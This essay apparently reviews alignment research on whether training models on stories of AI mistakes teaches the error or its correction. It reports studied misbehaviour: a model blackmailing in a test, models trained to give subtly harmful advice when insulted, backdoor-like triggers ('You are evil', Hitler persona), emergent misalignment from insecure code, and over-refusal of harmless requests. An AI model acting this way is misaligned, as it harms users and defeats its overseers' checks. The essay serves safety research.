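Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had already argued that such documents would have little lasting influence. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who feared that their scenario, *AI 2027*, would teach AIs to misbehave. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. For example, Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, and it seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. The group also discusses an experiment in which documents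 describing Claude as a frequent cheat made it cheat more, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group expects reinforcement learning to become still more influential as developers devote a larger share of their computing power to it.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's article objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation that post-training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about the blackmail test. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the email accounts and other tools that the test provided. The researchers think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

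The two positions are compatible, because post-training may determine how a model behaves in the situations it covers while pretraining still influences its behavior in others. Self-suspicion is meant for drastic and unusual acts, which post-training is least likely to have covered, so the AI Futures Project's argument is weaker for self-suspicion than for everyday conduct.

### Stories that show an AI's thoughts

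Kutasov and colleagues used their 12,000 stories, which narrate an AI character's thoughts, to try to change what the model falls back on. Many of the stories show the character setting boundaries, staying calm or managing its self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations, and they were not written specifically to prevent blackmail. Adding the stories to documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. With a large, carefully built set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

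It isn't clear whether the inner narration was responsible, because the stories also gave the model more text about admirable AIs. Kutasov and colleagues believe the emphasis on psychological health matters, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. Testing the narration would require the same stories with the thoughts removed. Another version could describe the thoughts in an observer's words, to test whether the model needs to read the reasoning as it seemed to the character.

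The researchers also checked whether the effects of document training survive reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The benefits of the documents persisted. However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of the stories, and rewarding harmless behaviour is an easy test of whether the benefits last. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

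The researchers got a stronger result from much less text when the user, rather than the AI, faced the ethical dilemma. They first generated situations like the blackmail test, in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI's responses also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens. The researchers then built conversations in which a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

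This resembles Grossmann and Kross's finding that people reason more wisely about a friend's relationship than about their own. But the shift from facing a dilemma to giving advice about it cannot explain the result by itself. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely as the last step in preparing the advice. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. The quality of the advice therefore mattered a great deal, and a fair comparison would apply equally careful rewriting to examples in which the AI faces the dilemma itself.

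The model applied what it had learned from other people's dilemmas to its own, unlike the Stanford students who read about a common bias and mostly denied having it. But its idea of a good AI remained somewhat separate from its idea of itself. After training on the constitution, models answered questions about values differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference.

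### Learning from characters who resemble the Assistant

In its body-language experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained copies of an open-weight model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories about a person who gives good advice on spreadsheets. The helper's body language suggests pleasure in the work in some stories and reluctance in others, but the helper never states the preference aloud. For example, one helper's fingers pause mid-keystroke, "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous".

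Afterwards the researchers asked the Assistant to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories in which they seemed to dislike them. The liking also spread to logic puzzles, which the Assistant chose 61% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral stories. The dislike hardly spread, and the Assistant still chose logic puzzles 32% of the time.

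In the spreadsheet stories, the character's attitude didn't conflict with the author's, so the result doesn't show which attitude the Assistant would learn from a story with an unreliable narrator, where the two do conflict.

A second experiment gives some reason to worry that a model trained on stories about a flawed character would adopt the character's behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the helper responded to an insult by switching to subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. The model whose training included the 100 stories never gave polite users harmful advice, so a developer who tested only polite conversations would have missed the problem.

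A set of stories about mistaken AIs could cause a similar problem if a few of them failed to show that the narrator was wrong. Suppose that 100 of 6,000 stories made the narrator's reasoning persuasive but left out the evidence against it. The model might learn to reason that way only in situations like those in these stories, and an average score on a general test could hide the damage. However, the saboteurs harmed people deliberately, and nobody has tested whether an honest mistake spreads as easily.

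*Story Imprinting* also reports which characters influence the Assistant most. The researchers mixed 4,000 stories about helpful, polite people with 4,000 about a contrasting type, and gave each type a different quirk, such as talking about bees or crows when told not to do something. When the contrasting characters were dismissive, the trained Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When the contrasting characters were polite people asking for help, the rates were about 30% and 20%. The researchers call this the affinity effect. When they told the model to act dismissively, it switched to the dismissive characters' quirk, so it had learned both.

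The resemblance can be hard for a writer to predict. In another experiment, the characters differed only in which university's mugs, clothing or diplomas appeared in the scene. The Assistant adopted the quirk of characters linked to universities such as Stanford and MIT 49.6% of the time, and that of characters linked to less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. Moral opinions spread similarly. When the characters from prestigious universities argued for prioritising future generations, 54.8% of the Assistant's answers to open questions favoured that view, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities to the two sides at random.

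This creates a difficulty for writers of unreliable narrators. To make a mistake tempting, they should give it to a narrator who is intelligent, courteous and well informed, but the Assistant seems especially likely to learn from such people. A foolish or rude narrator would be safer, but readers would learn less about how good reasoners go wrong.

In preliminary trials, stories about AIs had no significant advantage over stories about humans, so developers could also use the many stories people have already written about mistaken doctors or engineers. But the stories in these experiments were short and had little plot, and real training mixes stories with far more text of other kinds. Simple quirks persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chats, while the affinity experiments showed much weaker transfer in mixtures that resembled pretraining data.

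### First-person and third-person reflections

The closest test of voice used comments on web pages instead of stories. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to add a suitable character for the Assistant from the start of pretraining in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which builds on Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. They inserted short reflections, averaging 53 tokens in the main version, into about 10% of the documents. Each reflection is an assessment of the preceding text against a 35-article constitution the researchers wrote for the purpose. A special marker comes before each reflection, and the same marker introduces the Assistant's replies in post-training.

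The standard reflections are in the first person, but the researchers also trained a model on third-person ones. Another language model wrote both versions together, with instructions to give them the same substance and cite the same articles. Suppose a web page praised a landlord for tricking tenants out of their deposits. The first-person reflection might begin, "I don't find this trick clever, because the tenants needed that money," and the third-person one, "The trick is not clever, because the tenants needed that money."

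The researchers compared these versions in models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They used 678 questions, each with four plausible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. In one question, a town wants more households to compost their food scraps. The right answer is to show residents the evidence and let them decide, and the wrong ones include shaming them with their neighbours' behaviour. Guessing would score 25%. A model trained without reflections scored 26%, and one trained on first-person reflections scored 37%. The model trained on third-person reflections did about as well as the one trained without any, although it was slightly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

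In an earlier post, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues reported that first-person reflections protected better against jailbreaks than third-person ones. They proposed that a first-person reflection teaches the model about the speaker, who later becomes the Assistant, while a third-person reflection separates the speaker from the judgement.

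Post-training offers another explanation. Both models later trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the Assistant's answers expressed the constitution through first-person reflections. Only the first-person model had trained on this style throughout pretraining. Perhaps the third-person model had learned the same values but post-training failed to connect them with the Assistant.

Results from larger models, with 3 billion parameters, are mixed on this point. Minder and colleagues found that first-person reflections in pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas only if post-training used answers in the matching style. Matching the style made much less difference to how well the model followed the constitution, the measure on which the two voices differed. The mismatch may therefore account for only part of the gap. To settle the question, researchers would have to train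 four models, one for each combination of pretraining voice and post-training voice.

The size of the models also limits the comparison. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model with first-person reflections got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong, and the third-person model scored so close to chance that the test might have missed a small benefit. The published margins of error don't account for chance differences between training runs. At 3 billion parameters, first-person reflections raised the score from 55.2% to 66.7%, but the researchers did not compare them with third-person reflections at that size.

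Two other variations on the small model may help writers decide how to present a correction. Moving the reflections from the middle of each document to the end clearly lowered the constitution score. Stories in which the narrator admits doubts only on the last page might lose some of the benefit in the same way, though a comment on a web page isn't much like a confession in a story. In the second variation, the model could still read the harmful documents but trained only on the reflections about them, and its constitution score was close to that of the model without reflections. The reflections apparently worked better when the model also learned to predict the text they criticised, which is mildly encouraging for training models on bad reasoning together with a correction.

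### Someone to imitate

Minder and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence about how an AI should describe its own mistakes, because the speaker in their reflections judges other people's writing and is supposed to be right every time. An AI that writes "I had never asked about those who left" is judging itself after being wrong. If the first person makes the Assistant more likely to adopt what the narrator says, that should apply to the narrator's mistakes too, including "Our users are content." An unaware narrator would then be the riskiest choice. With a retrospective narrator, the outcome could depend on whether the story emphasizes the mistake or the correction more.

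Third-person reflections had little effect, although third-person stories changed the Assistant's behaviour in *Story Imprinting*. The model may need someone to imitate. Those stories contain a person who behaves in a certain way, while a third-person reflection contains a judgement but nobody who makes it. Writing "I" would then be only one way to supply that character. This explanation would also fit Tice and colleagues' results, because their documents describe AIs making choices. No experiment has tested it, and the differences in model size and training method could explain the contrast equally well.

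If the idea is right, the usual form of outside correction misses a chance to show the corrector's own reasoning. The head librarian's note about the booking system, for example, doesn't show the librarian checking anything. A longer version could show the librarian reading that complaints have fallen to 12, feeling pleased, and almost approving the rule for the other branches before deciding to look up the number of bookings. The librarian is knowledgeable, polite and helpful, much like the characters who had the most influence on the Assistant. The system's mistake would still be corrected from outside, but the model would also see, from the inside, how someone comes to doubt a convincing conclusion before acting on it.

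## Whether a model trained on corrected mistakes learns the mistake or the correction

Ordinary training on a story about a corrected mistake makes a model better at writing both the mistake and the correction. If the library's booking system argues at length that its users are content and only at the end admits that most have left, the model gets far more practice at the argument than at the admission. Experiments with false documents suggest that this is a real danger, while those with mathematics suggest that models can learn from mistakes, though where the correction appears seems to matter a great deal.

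### What each word of a story contributes

When a model trains on a document, it predicts each token from the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 3.0 if it was 5%. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty, and the formula is the same for tokens in a mistake and tokens in a correction.

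Suppose a retrospective narrator tells a 1,000-word story, with 850 words of confident error followed by 150 words of recognition. If words in both parts average the same number of tokens, 85% of the tokens the model learns to predict are in the error. The recognition may account for a little more than 15% of the training penalty, because a reversal is harder to predict. If the penalty averages 3 per word in the recognition and 2 per word in the error, the recognition accounts for 450 of a total of 2,150, or 21%. To account for half, its average penalty per word would have to be 5.7 times that of the error.

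The order of the error and the correction matters as well as their share of the text. When the model learns to predict word 300, its context doesn't include the confession that begins at word 851, so the confession can't help it treat the narrator as unreliable, though earlier clues can. A late confession is also a poor way to teach the model when to stop making an error. If the error takes up 50 sentences of 17 words, 49 of them are followed by another erroneous sentence and only one by recognition of the error. The table compares this with other ways of arranging the same 1,000 words.

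| Arrangement | Error words that count in training | Recognition words that count | Erroneous sentences that lead straight to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late reversal | 850 | 150 | 1 in 50 |
| Five errors of 170 words, each with 30 words of recognition after it | 850 | 150 | 5 in 50 |
| Three words, such as "That is wrong", after every erroneous sentence | 850 | 150 | 50 in 50 |
| One late reversal, with the error masked | 0 | 150 | 1 in 50, and only that one counts |

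Interleaving mistakes and corrections doesn't change the proportion of each, but it changes what the model learns to do after a mistaken step. The third arrangement would make a very bad story, but it resembles the format that has worked well in mathematics.

Masking keeps the error in the model's input but doesn't penalize the model for failing to predict it, so the whole training signal comes from the recognition. A developer would need almost seven masked stories to get as many trained words as one ordinary story provides. Masking doesn't help if the narrator is unaware of the error, because the story then contains no recognition to train on. It also doesn't make the recognition come earlier. A model might learn to notice a mistake only after 850 words of it, and by then an AI agent could have sent the blackmail email. Masking may also discard something useful, since Minder and colleagues'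 small model gained little from reflections on harmful documents unless it also learned to predict the documents.

### Labels that training ignores

A model can learn a false claim from a text even when the text is explicitly labelled as untrue. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In one version, strongly worded notices before and after each document said that its contents were untrue. Across four sets of claims, the models trained on this version treated the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. The average without the notices was about 15%, so the notices had no visible protective effect.

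Models handle such a notice correctly when it is in their prompt. Penman tentatively suggests that they fail to learn from it in training because it makes up so few of the tokens. The opening notice was in the model's context as it learned to predict every false sentence, so these results are discouraging even for stories whose narrator confesses in the first line.

A story about bad reasoning needs to convey a judgment about conduct, and the evidence that models learn such judgments is no better. Penman describes work by Mayne and colleagues, who named this effect "negation neglect". They trained one model on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and it adopted the misbehaviour nearly as often as a model trained on the same demonstrations without labels.

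*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a milder version of the effect. Disclaimers weakened the models' belief in false documents but didn't prevent it, although the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. Telling the models to pretend that the facts were true did prevent it, perhaps because the pretence gave them a reason to write the false statements without believing them. But in *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant took on the characters' traits even though the user always asked for a story, which ought to provide a similar reason.

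Models trained on invented facts don't seem to lose their general grasp of fiction. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested how well models distinguished real things from well-known fictional ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.992, and scores stayed close to that after training. So a trained model still has the concept of fiction but doesn't apply it to the new material. Sherlock Holmes may be easier to classify because many encyclopedia entries and reviews treat him as fictional, whereas a new training story has only its own text.

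If so, a developer could add texts in which readers discuss what the narrator got wrong. One of Penman's comparisons gives this idea some support. A model that was trained simultaneously on the false documents and on answers from a copy that had been told they were fictional treated the claims as fictional 95% of the time for one set and 100% for another. Penman's own method, which uses a separate learned component to alter the parameter changes that each document causes, reached about 91% without any notices.

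These experiments mostly concerned claims, and some repeated a single claim across about 10,000 documents. Unlike a notice, a retrospective narrator's verdict is part of the story and explains where the reasoning failed. That might make the verdict harder for a model to neglect, but nobody has tested this.

### When the context explains a bad act

The experiment with insecure code is more hopeful, because the context did change what the models learned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reviews and extends the original work by Betley and others. Models trained to slip security holes into code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Control models were trained on the same answers, but with users who had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned, presumably because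 the request gave the code an innocent explanation.

An honest mistake might be harmless for the same reason. Nothing about the booking system's error suggests a malicious character, but a model could still infer an overconfident one. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models on a character that confidently makes things up within one narrow field, such as health or car maintenance. The trait persisted even when prompts were harmless or only loosely related to the training. A narrator who states unsupported conclusions with total assurance reads much the same way, even if the narrator is reasoning sincerely rather than making things up.

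The educational control also prevented less misalignment than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and asked the trained models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Misaligned answers were close to zero, as before. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, with a note about legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the educational purpose apparently made the misalignment depend on a cue instead of preventing it.

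Dilution had a similar effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

An instruction can trigger trained behavior even when it means the opposite of the one used in training. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. The trained models almost never identified themselves as Hitler without the instruction, but they often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already found that models trained under a prompt describing them as evil behaved well by default and badly after short prompts such as "You are evil."

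A model trained on stories about mistaken AIs could therefore reason well in ordinary chats and badly when its situation resembles a story. In the library system's story, an AI manages a building and writes up its decisions, which is also the sort of work that real agents do. Warning the model not to reason like the system in the story might bring back the bad reasoning. Tests would need to include prompts that look like the stories.

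It is unclear how general these results are. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. Among the open-weight models it tested, those better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. The same paper calls the educational control "a graded quantity, not a floor", partly because another study found more misalignment after educational training than in the untrained model.

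### Mistakes with the correction right behind them

The clearest success comes from school-level arithmetic problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models on computer-generated problems in which some quantities depend on others. A typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. The researchers inserted such false starts into the worked solutions, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step.

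When each step in the training data had a 50% chance of a false start, accuracy on some of the hardest problems rose from 78% to 94%. The comparison model had trained on the same number of tokens without errors, so it had seen more problems. Ye and colleagues had warned that training on mistakes "can be dangerous", because a model might learn to make them, but masking the false starts proved unnecessary. Accuracy across all the tests averaged 97.5% without masking, 97.7% with it, and 91.8% when the training data had no errors.

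Part of the reason is that the errors were random. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight false starts, and the training text contains a false start half the time. Each correct continuation then has a probability of 25%, and each false start about 6%. A model that favours the most likely continuation will choose a correct one.

Persuasive fiction removes this protection, because a good writer makes the error look like the natural next step. If hundreds of narrators saw complaints fall and concluded that their users were content, that conclusion could become the model's most likely continuation. A set of stories would be safer if its narrators made many different mistakes, so that no single bad inference became more probable than the sound one.

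The stage of training also mattered. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and finetuned them on the corrected mistakes using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The models did not learn to correct errors. Full finetuning taught them to, but it took as much computation as pretraining on the mistakes. Detecting errors was much easier, and the models needed only a slight adjustment to do it with over 99% accuracy.

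This result raises a concern about training on stories. *Story Imprinting* changed the Assistant's preferences with only LoRA in its spreadsheet experiment. A short finetuning run might therefore teach a model the narrator's manner but be too light to teach the narrator's skill at self-correction. This is only a possibility, because the two experiments used very different models and tasks, but it is a reason to test for both the manner and the skill.

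Models that already reason at length may learn recovery more easily. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected a model's failed attempts at mathematics problems, cut each one off halfway and had the model continue it several times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and masked the failed beginning during finetuning. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 37.5%, while the same amount of training on solutions that were correct throughout raised it to 34.7%.

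AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 2.8 points is less than one problem. But training on recovered failures also did better on the six other benchmarks and at a larger model size. The advantage shrank when the researchers cut off the failed attempts three-quarters of the way through. On three of the seven benchmarks, the model then did no better than one trained on correct solutions. This is modest evidence against waiting until late to recognize the mistake.

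After this training, the model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times on one set of problems. The model trained on correct solutions wrote them 60 and 29 times. These counts show that the model's style changed, and it may also have checked its work more. A model trained on narrators who regret their mistakes could learn the style without learning to check its work.

### Making the model write the recovery

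Reinforcement learning can train a model without having it imitate the error at all. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by showing how easily a bad start can mislead models. They took the first 200 words of an unsafe model's reasoning and had four other models continue it. The four models' safety scores fell by more than a third on average.

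The researchers then trained the model to continue from flawed reasoning. For some harmful requests, they began the model's reasoning with text from a model inclined to comply, and for some harmless requests, with text from one that refused too readily. The model was rewarded only if its final answer was safe or helpful, as the request required. The injected text itself didn't count in training. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests, this method raised scores by 12.3% on directly harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. The jailbreak tests contained no injected reasoning, so the benefit carried over to reasoning the model began itself.

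Peng and colleagues also compared bad starts with good ones. Beginning the reasoning with safe text produced worse safety scores than injecting nothing, probably because the model could earn its reward by going along with that text. In the terms used for the firefighters' training, error stories worked better than success stories here. As the share of harmful requests with a bad start grew, safety first rose and then fell, and the researchers chose half as the best balance between safety and helpfulness. When all of the harmful requests had a bad start, the model didn't learn to begin safely by itself. Bad starts of up to 500 words generally helped, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. An 850-word error might also be too long, though a story is a different kind of text.

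A model may recover from an error without recognising it. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave models of three sizes a worked solution and a flawed attempt to continue. The models reached a valid solution 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, but when asked whether a flawed attempt was correct so far, they identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of the errors. They could apparently solve the problem afresh, an ability that may also partly explain the good results in Peng and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments. A system deciding whether to lock a drug cabinet has no worked solution, so to suspect its own reasoning it would have to recognise errors, which these models mostly failed to do.

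In a pilot, Qiu and Agarwal also trained two of the models on verified corrections. The models learned to predict the corrections, but none of the versions recovered better from flawed beginnings when writing freely. For stories, this would mean a model that can complete a narrator's confession but never produces one when writing freely.

### A narrator worth copying

A writer needs an earnest and capable AI narrator to make a mistake convincing, and the affinity effect in *Story Imprinting* suggests that the Assistant learns most from characters of that kind. But the same narrator also recognises the mistake, and whatever makes its overconfidence easy to copy should make that recognition easy to copy too. What the model learns may therefore depend on what the narrators have in common. If they all make different mistakes but catch them by checking something they had taken for granted, the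 checking is repeated across the stories and no single mistake is. Unfortunately, the stories also repeat a period of unjustified certainty, which usually lasts much longer than the checking, and a story whose narrator never notices the mistake contains no checking at all.

A librarian who nearly approves the booking rule and then looks up the figures is a safer example, because this character is wrong for only a sentence or two. But readers see little of how a bad argument builds up over several steps, each reasonable given the last, as the blackmail reasoning did.

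Another option is to use training data in chat format, where developers often train only on the Assistant's reply, as in *Story Imprinting*. They could put the narrator's mistaken argument in the user's message and the recognition in the reply, which would mask the error automatically. But the model would then practise correcting somebody else's mistake, and Tsui found that models often correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own reply. The methods of Chen and colleagues and Peng and colleagues avoid this problem because the bad reasoning appears as the model's own. Developers could do the same with a story by masking the narrator's argument up to the moment of doubt and training the model to continue from there in the same voice.

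No published study appears to have tried any of these arrangements with AI narrators who reason sincerely and go wrong.

### When a model doubts sound work

A model could also learn the correction too well and abandon sound conclusions. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 conclusions are wrong. After training, it catches 40 of them but also abandons 10% of the 950 sound ones, which is 95. If both errors are equally harmful, the system has become worse. If acting on a wrong conclusion does ten times as much harm as abandoning a right one, it has become much better. Suspicion is therefore more useful before locking a drug cabinet than before answering a question about opening hours.

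The available measurements suggest that the amount of corrected mistakes in training matters. Ye and colleagues' models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem when 20% of the steps in training had a false start, but two to four times when 50% did. Masking the false starts made the models go back less often. Their correct solutions still contained almost no unnecessary calculations. In Qiu and Agarwal's pilot, larger amounts of correction sometimes lowered accuracy more broadly.

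In safety training, the usual symptom is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous. One of the models that Peng and colleagues tested originally scored 90.4 out of 100 for helpfulness on such requests. Its score fell to 78.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning on their mixture of requests, and to 78.4 after a method that used only safety data. After training with bad starts of both kinds, it scored 91.9. The other model lost no helpfulness on this test under ordinary training.

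The overcautious starts gave the model practice at overriding needless doubt as well as recklessness. Stories could do the same by including narrators who err by being too suspicious. In one version of the hospital story, the system would find the paper orders, confirm them with the ward, and then withhold the morphine for another hour while it looked for a reason to distrust them. It would confess that it had enough evidence after the first call.
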